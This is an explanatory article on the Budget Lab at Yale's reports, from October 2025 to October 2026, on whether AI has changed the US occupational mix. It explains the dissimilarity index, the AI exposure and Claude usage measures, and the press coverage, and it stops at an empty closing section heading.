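# The Budget Lab at Yale's reports on AI and the US labor market

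## What the Budget Lab measures and how

The Budget Lab at Yale is a policy research center at Yale Law School. Since October 2025 it has published reports on whether artificial intelligence is changing which jobs Americans hold. The reports cover the whole US labor market rather than particular firms or professions, and as of October 2026 they had found no economy-wide disruption.

Natasha Sarin, Danny Yagan and Martha Gimbel founded the Lab in April 2024 to analyze federal proposals such as tax cuts and tariffs, before it took up AI and jobs, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*. All three had worked on economic policy in the Biden administration. MGHPCC, a research computing center in Massachusetts, describes the Lab as nonpartisan. The Lab publishes its detailed methods and code online, which gives readers some way to check that description.

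Gimbel, the executive director, wrote the first AI report with Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee. The Lab released it on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). Executives had spent that year predicting mass white-collar job loss. In May, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen cite that forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and remark that evidence had not kept pace with the technology. The Lab's researchers describe the same gap in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They reason that if tools such as ChatGPT were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk.

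### From a household survey to one number

The Budget Lab uses data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which the US Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the survey to calculate the official unemployment rate and break it down by age, race and gender (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). The survey also records what work people do, so researchers can calculate the occupational mix, meaning the share of employed people in each occupation.

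To express how far the mix has moved between two dates, the Lab uses an index of dissimilarity. Datamation gives the measure that name, and the blogger Dave Friedman, who is critical of the study, adds that the Lab built it from CPS data and compared the mix month by month. Sociologists have long used the same index to measure segregation. Its standard formula is:

D = ½ Σ |share now − share at the start|

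The sum runs over all occupations, and the vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. Here is an invented economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| B | 30% | 31% | 1 point |
| C | 20% | 23% | 3 points |

The changes add up to 8 points, and half of that is 4, so D is 4%. This means 4 workers in every 100 would have to switch occupation to restore the first mix, with 3 moving from C to A and 1 from B to A. The formula halves the sum because the raw sum counts each shifted point twice, once as a loss in one occupation and once as a gain in another.

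Some economists do not halve the sum of the absolute changes. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) adds up the changes over a decade and calls the total "churn". In its example, half of one hundred occupations have 0.5% of workers each and the other half have 1.5% each. If the two halves trade places, churn is 1, or 100%, while the index of dissimilarity is 50%, the share of workers who would have to change occupations. Comparing figures from the two literatures therefore requires halving churn and checking how finely each study divides up occupations. Deming and colleagues use only about 20 broad groups. In the invented economy above, if A and C are merged into one occupation, its share falls only from 70% to 69%, and the index, D, drops from 4% to 1% although the same people hold the same jobs.

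Because D uses shares, it stays at zero if every occupation shrinks by the same 5%. It also doesn't show the direction or cause of a change, so a rise in hospital jobs adds as much to D as an equally large fall in programming jobs. Deming and colleagues consider it an advantage that D treats gains and losses alike, and they prefer shares to job counts because the size of the labor force changes. Sampling error is a problem because it raises D. Each month's shares are estimates, some too high and some too low, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling. D would therefore be somewhat above zero even if the true shares never changed.

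### The historical comparison

To judge whether a D of 4% after three years is unusual, the Lab compares the AI period with the periods that followed earlier technologies. It sets a start date for each technology: 1984 for computers, 1996 for the internet and November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, for generative AI. The researchers take the occupational mix at that date as the baseline and measure how far the mix has moved from it each month, so they can compare the technologies the same number of months after their start dates. The first report covered 33 months of the AI period and found slightly faster change than in the earlier periods.

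The comparison of AI with computers and the internet depends heavily on the start date chosen for each. Computers and the internet, unlike ChatGPT, have no single release date. In a review of the research for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko describes 1984 and 1996 as the starts of the "commercial" computer and internet eras. Those dates are reasonable, but they are still a judgment, since offices had computers before 1984.

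November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, may be too early a starting point for measuring AI's effect on the labor market. Gimbel told Charter, a publication about the workplace, that people were not relying on ChatGPT for tasks at work that month. Starting then includes a period when the technology could hardly have changed employment, which makes the AI period look calmer than it might with a later start. But starting then can also exaggerate AI's effect, because the measured change includes the effects of everything else that was happening in late 2022. Gimbel's example is that the Federal Reserve was in the middle of raising interest rates, so the labor market should have slowed anyway.

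The pandemic also complicates the choice of baseline. Kolko points out that the occupational mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, whereas the pace looks ordinary when measured from ChatGPT's release. These findings are compatible because the longer period includes the pandemic and its aftermath. A shorter period can also misleadingly show more change than a longer one if it starts in the middle of such a shock. Suppose restaurant workers fall from 10% of employment to 8% during lockdowns and then return to 10%. Their share is the same as before the pandemic but 2 points above its low, and AI caused none of that increase.

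The choice of comparison period affects how fast recent change looks. Deming and colleagues found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable stretch in their data, which go back to 1880, and the starting point for the internet comparison falls within it. Recent change is therefore slightly faster than change during an unusually stable period. It would look small compared with the change from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was disappearing and office work was growing.

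For these reasons, the height of the curve seems less informative than its shape around the start date, November 2022. If change had sped up only after that date, AI would be a possible cause, but the researchers report that it had begun speeding up earlier. This check is also limited, because a technology that firms adopt slowly may not produce a visible bend in any particular month.

### Sorting workers by AI exposure

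The index of dissimilarity includes no measure of AI, so the Lab's second test scores each occupation for AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The researchers sort occupations into low-, middle- and high-exposure groups and track each group's share of all workers. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the high-exposure group's share should shrink.

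The Budget Lab also measures how exposed unemployed people's previous occupations are to AI. Rising exposure among the unemployed would suggest that workers in AI-exposed jobs were losing work more often or taking longer to find it. Datamation reports that the Lab also broke this down by how long people had been out of work. The measure can't include people who have never held a job, such as some new graduates, because they have no previous occupation to score.

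The exposure scores come from researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, started from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. The version they used had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Human raters, and separately the language model GPT-4, judged whether access to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) would cut the time for a task by at least half without loss of quality. Each task or work activity received one of three labels:

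- E0: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1: the model alone, through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2: the model alone does not, but software built on top of it could.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with tasks that O\*NET marks as core counting double. The low estimate includes only E1 tasks, the middle one adds E2 tasks at half weight, and the high one counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. An invented occupation with four equally important tasks, one labeled E1, one E2 and two E0, would have an exposure of 25% on the low estimate, 37.5% on the middle one and 50% on the high one. For real occupations, the averages based on human raters' labels were 14%, 30% and 46%, so much of the measured exposure depends on software that developers mostly had not yet built in early 2023.

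Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold for their labels "somewhat arbitrary" and concede that their raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations. On the low estimate, human and GPT-4 labels agreed 81% of the time, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance because both tagged only about 15% of tasks as E1. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 scores was 0.22 on the low estimate and 0.59 on the middle estimate. The scores match more closely when averaged over whole occupations, which is the level the Lab needs.

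A more basic problem is that exposure scores do not distinguish work that AI takes over from work that AI helps people do. Occupations with high scores could lose jobs, or their output could rise and employers could hire more people. The prediction that the high-exposure group will shrink holds only if AI replaces workers more than it helps them.

### Records of actual use

The Lab's second way of ranking occupations is by AI usage, meaning what people actually do with AI. The usage data come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used Clio to analyze conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. In Clio, Claude sorts the conversations and researchers receive only aggregated results. The task analysis matched each of one million conversations to the closest O\*NET task. To protect privacy, the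 data include only tasks that appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

Clio also sorted conversations by how the user and Claude divided the work. Automation covers handing over a whole task, such as formatting a document, and repeatedly pasting error messages back until the code runs. Augmentation covers drafting something together over several rounds, asking for an explanation, and having Claude check work the user has already done. By this count, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is blurry because they could not observe what people did with an answer after copying it out of the chat window. For example, a conversation in which a user delegates a first draft counts as automation even if the user then spends an hour rewriting it.

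The sample leans heavily toward programming, with computer and mathematical occupations accounting for 37.2% of the conversations. Only about 4% of occupations showed use across at least three quarters of their tasks. A conversation matched to an occupation did not necessarily come from someone in that occupation. For example, a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from a person planning dinner.

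The sample also left out business customers, who use Claude differently. The later *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) covers companies that build Claude into their own software through its API. Among their transcripts, 77% showed automation and 12% augmentation, while chatbot use remained split almost evenly between the two. A ranking of occupations by chatbot use could therefore miss the kind of use most likely to replace workers. The Lab's researchers make a similar point in their Brookings article, where they see the larger risk in firms that redesign whole workflows.

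Estimates of automation also depend on how researchers treat tasks that never appear in the Claude data. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, only two appear in the data, and users mostly automate both. Automation accounts for 100% of tasks if the researcher drops the other eight, but 20% if the researcher counts them as zero. According to Datamation, this choice changes the share of workers in automation-heavy occupations in the Lab's data from about 70% to low single digits, so it is hard to rely much on either figure.

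### When the two tests disagree

The index of dissimilarity and the exposure groups use the same survey, but the index can rise while each group's share of workers stays the same. Suppose programmers and data analysts each make up 10% of workers, both jobs are highly exposed to AI, and everyone else has a job with low exposure. If programmers then fall to 7% and analysts rise to 13%, the index is 3%, but the high-exposure group still has 20% of workers.

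The opposite case is impossible as long as the exposure scores stay fixed. Sorting occupations into exposure groups merges them, as with A and C above, and merging can hide movement but never create it. If the high-exposure group's share of employment falls by 3 percentage points, D must be at least 3%.

A programmer who loses a job to AI is more likely to look for work close to programming than for work as a roofer, so early on we might expect workers to move between jobs within the high-exposure group. That group's share of workers could hold steady even if many people made such moves. A steady share is therefore better evidence against a large net exit from exposed work than against movement within it.

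The answer also depends on which ranking defines the groups. Kolko notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on usage. An office clerk who becomes a software developer may stay in the same exposure group, but would move from the bottom group to the top if the groups were sorted by Claude usage.

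## The first report, October 2025

In its first report, the Lab applied these tests to the 33 months from November 2022 to August 2025. The researchers found no change that was large enough, or close enough in time to ChatGPT's release, to attribute to AI. Some of the findings are much stronger evidence than others, and press accounts differ on several figures.

### A faster change that started too early

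In their Brookings article, the researchers describe the change in the occupational mix as "marginally faster" than after computers or the internet. *The Job Market Might Be a Mess* (Urwin, 2025), a summary for the technology site Built In, puts the difference from the internet period at about one percentage point, equivalent to roughly 1.6 million workers.

That figure is not very reliable. Urwin mistakes the index for the share of workers who switched jobs, and also gives levels of under 5% for the AI period, about 6% for computers and just over 7% for the internet. Those levels would mean the AI period had the least change of the three, which contradicts both the one-point gap and the researchers' account. The gap is probably the better number because its direction is right, but it is only a rough guide to the size of the difference.

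A gap of about one point is good evidence that AI had not yet changed the mix of jobs much faster than earlier technologies did, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's eventual effect. *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (Nolan, 2025) points out that computers took nearly ten years to become common in offices and longer to change how offices worked. An early pace like that of computers could therefore come before a large change or a small one.

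The Lab also looked further back. According to Urwin, occupations changed much faster in the 1950s, during the postwar boom. Alleyne (2025), in *Yale Study*, reports that AI's effect so far seems negligible compared with data from the 1940s and 1950s. The experience of the 1950s also shows that the mix of occupations can change quickly in a strong economy.

The timing of the shifts matters more than their pace. Nolan reports that most were already under way in 2021, so ChatGPT cannot have started them, though it could have kept them going. Without AI, the reshuffling after the pandemic might have died down in 2023, and the index does not show whether it would have.

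The researchers checked three industries where we might expect to see AI's effects first: information (which includes software, publishing and film), finance, and professional and business services. The mix of jobs had shifted more in all three than in the economy as a whole, most of all in information. But Datamation reports that these trends also began before ChatGPT and that the industries had long been volatile. Urwin gives an index of 14% for information after 33 months. The sector employs only about 2% of American workers, so the survey reaches few of its workers and sampling error probably accounts for some of the 14%. The Financial Times' *AI is not killing jobs, finds new US study* describes ChatGPT as rapidly changing the mix of jobs for tech workers, which is hard to reconcile with a trend that began before its release.

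*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) supports the Lab on timing, using different data. It used state unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to claim benefits. In AI-exposed occupations, this risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and leveled off afterward. The model initially showed a large effect after the launch that a researcher could easily have attributed to AI, but almost none of it remained once the model included interest rates and allowed them to affect exposed occupations more than others.

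In a few states, however, including California and Washington, the risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after the launch, and Frank and colleagues accept that they can't rule out AI as a cause there from timing alone. Their records also miss people who lose a job and take a worse one without claiming benefits.

### Exposed jobs and the unemployed

The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs barely changed. Datamation reports that they had been stable since early 2023, and Urwin reports that the results were similar when the researchers grouped workers by automation and augmentation in the Claude data.

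This test can detect large job losses more easily than small ones. If the high-exposure group holds a third of all jobs and loses a tenth of them, its share of employment falls from 33.3% to 31.0%, which should show up in the survey. If it loses only one in a hundred, its share falls to 33.1%, which is hard to tell from noise. The test is therefore too coarse to detect every effect of AI, although Futurism's *New Yale Study Finds AI Has Had Essentially Zero Impact on Jobs* tells readers to expect a decline if AI is having any impact at all. The result is strong evidence against mass replacement but provides very little evidence about individual occupations such as translation.

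*AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar 2025) lists four studies based on the CPS, including the Lab's and one of Chandar's own, that found at most small changes in exposed jobs. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the Lab's particular choices produced its result. But because all four studies use the CPS, their agreement can't reveal a fault in the survey.

The researchers also looked among the unemployed for workers displaced by AI. On average, AI could speed up about 25% to 35% of the tasks in unemployed people's previous jobs, according to Datamation, and the share was no higher for people who had been out of work longer. It should have been higher for them if AI were pushing large numbers of office workers into long spells of unemployment. The measure leaves out people who gave up looking for work or quickly took a lower-paid job.

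Arithmetic may partly explain why this finding seems to conflict with the rising risk that Frank and colleagues found in exposed occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, shows unemployment since 2022 rising by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But exposed workers usually start with lower unemployment, so their smaller rise in points is a larger rise in proportion, which is what Frank and colleagues measure. With invented starting rates of 2% for the most exposed and 5% for the least exposed, unemployment would have risen by nearly 40% and 17% respectively. Some of what Frank and colleagues found is also a return to normal after the pandemic, when people in exposed occupations were more likely to keep their jobs because they could more often work from home.

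### Recent graduates

To study young workers, the Lab compared the jobs of college graduates aged 20–24 with those of graduates aged 25–34. The two groups' occupations had become slightly less similar in the latest months. Urwin puts the difference at three percentage points and Futurism at about six. Neither figure is reliable, because they conflict and Urwin dates the reading to 44 months after November 2022, which was still in the future when the report came out.

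The CPS includes few recent graduates in any one occupation, and the researchers warned about the small sample. Sampling error could produce a few points of drift or hide a real shift of the same size. The researchers thought the drift might reflect AI or a cooling labor market.

The Financial Times reports that unemployment among those aged 20–24 with a bachelor's degree rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August, a period that includes graduation season. It concludes from the similar job mix that technology had little to do with the rise. The argument has some merit, because AI should affect some occupations more than others and so change the mix. But the mix includes only graduates who found work. If firms cut junior hiring evenly across the office jobs that most graduates take, many more graduates would be unemployed and the mix would stay the same.

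### Exposure and actual use

The researchers found little correlation between the exposure scores and Anthropic's records of Claude use. Coding and writing made up a large share of the chats, which the Brookings article attributes to Claude's reputation for both and to how easily people can use AI for them.

This weakens the finding about steady exposure shares. If people in many highly exposed jobs were hardly using AI, their numbers would have held steady however good AI was at replacing them. But the mismatch may have more to do with Claude than with the scores. Chandar cites research by Tomlinson and colleagues in which the same scores closely tracked the use of Microsoft's Copilot. So it is safer to conclude that the use of one company's chatbot is a poor guide to AI use across the economy than that workers in exposed occupations were ignoring AI.

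The researchers were more worried by the 77% rate of automation among Anthropic's business customers. That rate measures how firms hand tasks to Claude and can't be converted into a number of jobs lost. A company that has Claude sort its customer emails may have replaced an employee or started sorting emails that nobody sorted before.

### The authors' explanation

The Brookings article argues that little had changed, even though anyone could use ChatGPT for free, because organizations take longer to put AI to work than to get access to it. Firms have to deal with privacy, security, liability and missing data, and these problems are worse in law, finance and medicine than in software or freelance editing. "Three years is nothing for a general-purpose technology," Kinder told Roytburg (2025), in *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*. Gimbel blamed the weak job market on a slowing economy, an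 aging population and lower immigration.

The researchers see their results as closer to "AI as normal technology" than to forecasts of a rapid takeoff. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will transform society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The Brookings article contrasts this view with AI 2027, a project that forecasts much faster change. But AI 2027 places most of the upheaval in 2027, so a quiet labor market in August 2025 is consistent with both views and does not show which is right.

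The authors' own examples also suggest a second explanation, that AI mostly helps the people who use it. The Brookings article mentions radiologists, who are busier and better paid than ever, while discussing the obstacles to adoption in medicine. In Roytburg's interview, however, radiologists already rely heavily on AI imaging tools, and Gimbel's point is that exposure may change a job without removing it. If slow adoption has protected workers, job losses could follow once firms catch up, but they may not if AI mostly helps workers.

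Language Log's *AI*, a linguist's blog post on the report, adds the possibility that some new systems create work. The linguist's university had to hire staff after outsourcing its personnel functions to an "enterprise AI platform" that required far more record-keeping. This is only an anecdote, but such hiring would counter job losses from automation.

Better usage data would help to separate these explanations. The researchers asked Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other leading AI companies to release figures on use by individuals and businesses, including through APIs. Anthropic had published some of this data, and OpenAI had shared summary statistics. They also promised to check the labor market every month, because their results described the past and were not a forecast.

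### "AI is not killing jobs"

The report claims only that "the broader labor market has not experienced a discernible disruption" since ChatGPT's release. This allows for losses in particular occupations and for disruption that a household survey can't detect.

Many headlines dropped these qualifications. The Financial Times ran "AI is not killing jobs", although the report had only failed to detect large losses. The Register went further with "AI has had zero effect on jobs so far", which Language Log quotes, and Futurism used "Essentially Zero Impact". Other coverage stayed closer to the report. Nicolaci da Costa's CNN story, *AI is not yet replacing workers in the US, researchers find*, kept the "yet" and said that the analysis did not predict the future. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* answered "Not yet" and included the researchers' remark that AI may be adding to unemployment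 among early-career workers.

The stronger reading came partly from the press and partly from Gimbel, who told the Financial Times that the researchers had looked in many different ways and "really cannot find any sign that this is happening". Kinder was more careful, telling Roytburg, "Our paper does not say there's been no impact."

The Financial Times covered the report alongside a British Standards Institution survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries, 39% of whom said AI had led them to cut entry-level roles. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the survey did not measure how many roles each firm had cut and the Lab's data did not cover most of the countries.

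Employers explicitly attributed 17,375 US job cuts to AI from January to September 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). They attributed 293,753 cuts to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, and 208,227 to economic conditions. Employers may overstate or understate AI's role. But even if AI caused all 17,375 cuts, that is about one employed American in 9,000, far too few to be distinguishable from zero in the Lab's index.

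## The updates, from late 2025 to late 2026

The Lab's conclusion did not change over the following year. The researchers had promised to check the labor market every month, but the press reported new results only four times after the first report, in February, spring, June and October 2026. The Lab may have updated its figures at other times without press coverage. By October it planned to update its analysis "regularly", according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

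The only possible sign of an update in late 2025 comes from the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which reports that the Lab compared industries using data up to August 2025 and found that layoffs in a sector had little to do with its exposure to AI. The first report's data also end in August, so this could be a loose summary of that report rather than a separate analysis.

*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune on February 2, covers the first clearly new report. The report's data probably end no later than December 2025, because the government normally publishes each month's survey results early in the next month. The occupational mix was still shifting, but not fast enough to suggest a major disruption. People from jobs highly exposed to AI were also staying unemployed for about as long as before.

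Rogelberg presents length of unemployment as one of the report's two main measures. The first report had already compared people with shorter and longer spells out of work. The average length can mislead at the start of a wave of layoffs, because the survey asks people how long they have been looking so far, and newly laid-off workers pull the average down. If ten people have been looking for 20 weeks and another ten lost their jobs two weeks ago, the average falls from 20 weeks to 11 even though unemployment has doubled. A steady average is therefore better evidence about how easily exposed workers find new jobs than about how many of them lose jobs.

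A later Fortune story extends both findings through March 2026, 40 months after ChatGPT's release. It reuses a comment Gimbel made for the February story.

In June, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment. As in the first report, the early months of the AI period looked slightly more turbulent than those of earlier technologies. Traders Union added that AI was changing the content of jobs more than it was eliminating them. The CPS can't show this, because it records people's occupations, not how they do their work.

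The October 14 analysis came almost four years after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes reports that the Lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly corresponded to AI's arrival. EconoTimes was still citing this analysis on November 3.

The updates all measure change from November 2022, so each one mostly repeats the previous one's data and adds a few months, and they are not independent tests. The added months still matter. The first report's result was easy to explain by how recently firms had started using AI, and that explanation gets a little weaker with each update that finds little change.

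### Comparing the exposure measures

The findings about exposed workers are only as good as the scores that identify those workers. Gimbel told Charter in early 2026 that the scores had probably not picked out the affected jobs perfectly. With Joshua Kendall and Ryan Kulsakdinun, Gimbel took up the problem in a companion paper, *Labor Market AI Exposure: What Do We Know?* (2026). The Lab also released an exposure dataset, which probably belongs to that paper. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, lists its seven measures, which come from five studies:

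- Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings, in one version by humans and one by GPT-4.
- Eisfeldt and colleagues' model-based estimates of how much generative AI could raise productivity, in one version for all tasks and one for core tasks only.
- Felten and colleagues' scores, which match AI's capabilities to the human abilities that each job needs.
- Tomlinson and colleagues' scores, which they infer from people's actual use of an AI tool.
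- Webb's scores, which match the text of AI patents to job tasks.

The measures differ somewhat in what they cover. Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, explains that Webb considers only automation, while Felten and colleagues do not distinguish between supporting workers and replacing them. Computer programmers still rank as highly exposed on both measures, and on a third by Eloundou and colleagues. Webb puts them above 94% of occupations. Felten and colleagues score them 1.272, compared with 0.034 for manicurists, and Eloundou and colleagues score them 0.9. The three measures use different scales, so only their rankings of jobs can be compared.

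The Lab also combined six of the measures into a composite, using a weighted average that captures as much as possible of the variation they share. It left out Webb's patent-based measure, which would have had a much smaller weight than the others, suggesting that it has relatively little in common with them. Some of the agreement among the other six is to be expected, because they come from only four studies.

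*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares a different set of seven measures, including one that its researchers built from Anthropic and OpenAI usage data. It finds that the projections differ markedly because of researchers' assumptions and methods. But in measures published since 2021, physical jobs consistently score as less exposed than investigative, artistic and entrepreneurial ones, and in newer measures, better-paid jobs generally score higher. The link with pay may not hold for the best-paid jobs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores jobs by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), finds that exposure peaks in the eighth of ten wage groups and is lowest among executives.

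The Lab can be fairly confident that roofers belong in a lower exposure group than accountants. It can be less confident in how it ranks office jobs, where we expect many of AI's early effects.

Adhikari also compared the Lab's exposure dataset with Claude use in 586 occupations. The rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the measure, so more exposed occupations tended to use Claude more. The ordinary correlation, which also depends on how much more they used it, was only 0.22 to 0.36. Programmers and software developers account for over 13% of use, far more than their exposure would predict. The first report's finding of little correlation between exposure and use may therefore be due in large part to a few occupations with very heavy use. Payroll clerks and legal secretaries, however, do have high exposure and little use.

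### When a different model assigns the scores

Researchers often have language models rate the tasks, and the ratings depend heavily on which model they choose. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score identical tasks using the field's dominant scoring rules. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57%. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, one of the three researchers reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

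None of this affects the index of dissimilarity, which uses no exposure scores. It matters for the exposure groups, although perhaps less than one would expect from those numbers. If the Lab ranks occupations by score and divides the ranking into groups of fixed size, the groups change only when a model puts the occupations in a different order, not when it scores them all higher.

Errors in the exposure ranking can hide a real effect. Suppose AI threatens the jobs of 100 workers but not those of another 100, and it eliminates 10 of the threatened jobs. If the scores classify every worker correctly, the high-exposure group's share of employment falls from 50% to 47.4%. If they put 30 workers from each side in the wrong group, the share falls only to 48.9%, a drop that a survey could easily miss.

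Errors in the scores can also change the sign of an estimate, which is worse than blurring it. When Yin and colleagues used different models' scores in the same employment analysis, the estimated effect on individuals varied by a factor of 2.4. The county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but insignificant with another's. A null result based on one set of scores might therefore not hold with another set.

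Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) analyzed CPS data using several measures of AI exposure, according to Jed Kolko's review for Brookings. They found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations, and the result was broadly the same with each measure. The Lab's similar finding is therefore less likely to result from its choice of scores. But several measures rely on the same database of job tasks, so they could share mistakes.

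Even with better rating models, the number of workers counted as exposed would depend on how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call this "a choice that no data can settle". They had seven models rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, and the models' labels differed most from the 2023 GPT-4 scores on these tasks. The version of the new index that they calibrated to Claude use counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if such tasks get half credit, as in Eloundou and colleagues' middle estimate, and more if they get none.

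Measures of actual use have a similar weakness. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment analysis ten times, changing only the source of the usage data. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and Claude's consumer and business records gave effects in opposite directions. Computer and mathematical jobs account for 52% of the business conversations but only 3.4% of US employment. After Yin and Ogut reweighted the Claude data to match the workforce, the estimate shrank by 93% and was indistinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, the estimate shrank by 42% and remained significant.

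This makes it harder to interpret the Lab's finding that AI use has no connection to employment, at least where the Lab measured use with Claude data. It also weakens studies that report job losses based on Claude data.

### Employment and wages

The occupational mix does not measure pay. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cites a Budget Lab analysis that found no evidence that large language models were affecting US employment or wages. The column does not describe the analysis's data or method, but it relays the caveat that the strength of the finding depends on whether researchers can separate the arrival of these models from other shocks to the labor market.

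That caveat would fit a common design in this field, which compares more and less exposed workers before and after ChatGPT's release. The less exposed workers are a guide to what would have happened to the others without AI, so the comparison misleads if something else affects the two groups differently. In Frank and colleagues' data, for example, interest rates accounted for most of an apparent AI effect. Such differences could also hide real losses from AI. If tariffs hurt factory workers, who are less exposed to AI, exposed workers would look better by comparison.

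In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) reached a different conclusion about pay. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with high Claude use, with no detectable effect on employment. If they are right, AI could be holding down wages without changing the occupational mix.

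There is reason to doubt the estimate because it is largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and many of them barely appear in Claude's records. According to Yin and Ogut, food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs but account for 0.7% of the conversations. Other evidence on pay is closer to the Lab's result. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a January 2026 survey covering nearly 36% of the US workforce, which found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations. It also cites a study of Danish employment records that found essentially no effect on wages or hours.

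### AI washing

By early 2026 journalists were using the Lab's results in an argument over AI washing, the practice of blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Gimbel told Rogelberg that no executive was going to announce, "Hi, I'm a really bad CEO." Tariffs, lower immigration and policy uncertainty had made companies harder to run, and in Gimbel's view chief executives would rather tell investors they are adapting to new technology than admit they handled these problems badly.

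Gimbel also told Charter that a local hardware store does not announce its hiring decisions, and that a chief executive who expects business as usual gets little coverage. The statements in the news would therefore give a skewed picture even if every executive were honest. A survey avoids some of this problem. Fortune cites a February 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which nearly 90% of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia said AI had had no impact on employment over the previous three years.

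The layoff counts are harder to interpret. Rogelberg cites an Oxford Economics report that used data from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed 55,000 US job cuts to AI, or 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were presenting layoffs caused by past over-hiring as good news.

But the figure through September had been only 17,375, so employers blamed AI for more than twice as many cuts in October and November as in the previous nine months combined. AI may have displaced more people that fall, or employers may have become more likely to cite it. We can't tell which from the counts, because they record the reasons employers give.

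The Lab's results can't show whether AI caused Amazon's job cuts, though Rogelberg treats them as support for the company's explanation. Amazon had announced more than 30,000 cuts since October 2025 and blamed bureaucracy rather than AI. That is too few jobs to show up in the occupational mix, so the Lab's charts would look the same whether AI had caused all of the cuts or none. The Lab's data do count against the idea that AI has already displaced workers on a national scale.

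According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that there was some AI washing and some real displacement, but that he didn't know the proportions. He expected the effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

### A recession as the next test

Gimbel does not think the results so far mean that workers are safe, and in the interview with Charter objected to people using the Lab's work to argue that they are. Gimbel said it would be unusual for a new technology to cause no disruption at all.

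Gimbel told Rogelberg that the next big test would be a recession, because firms under pressure have more reason to adopt labor-saving technology. She gave the example of the Napoleonic Wars, when trade restrictions pushed British mill owners to invest in machines that displaced weavers. Many firms in 2026 had not yet faced that kind of pressure. Rogelberg cited PwC data in which 56% of companies said they were getting nothing out of AI.

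Gimbel applies similar reasoning to individual industries. She told Charter that she was particularly worried about arts, entertainment and media, because AI is already fairly good at that work and the industry was under financial strain before AI arrived.

In a recession, though, AI's effect would be hard to isolate, because both of the measures that Gimbel expects to reveal a large effect would change even without AI. The occupational mix would shift, since construction and manufacturing usually lose jobs faster than health care does, and unemployment would last longer for almost all jobless workers. The recovery might be more informative. If employers rehired builders and factory workers but did not refill office jobs exposed to AI, AI would be a more plausible cause than the recession.

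## Evidence on young workers, and what the method can miss

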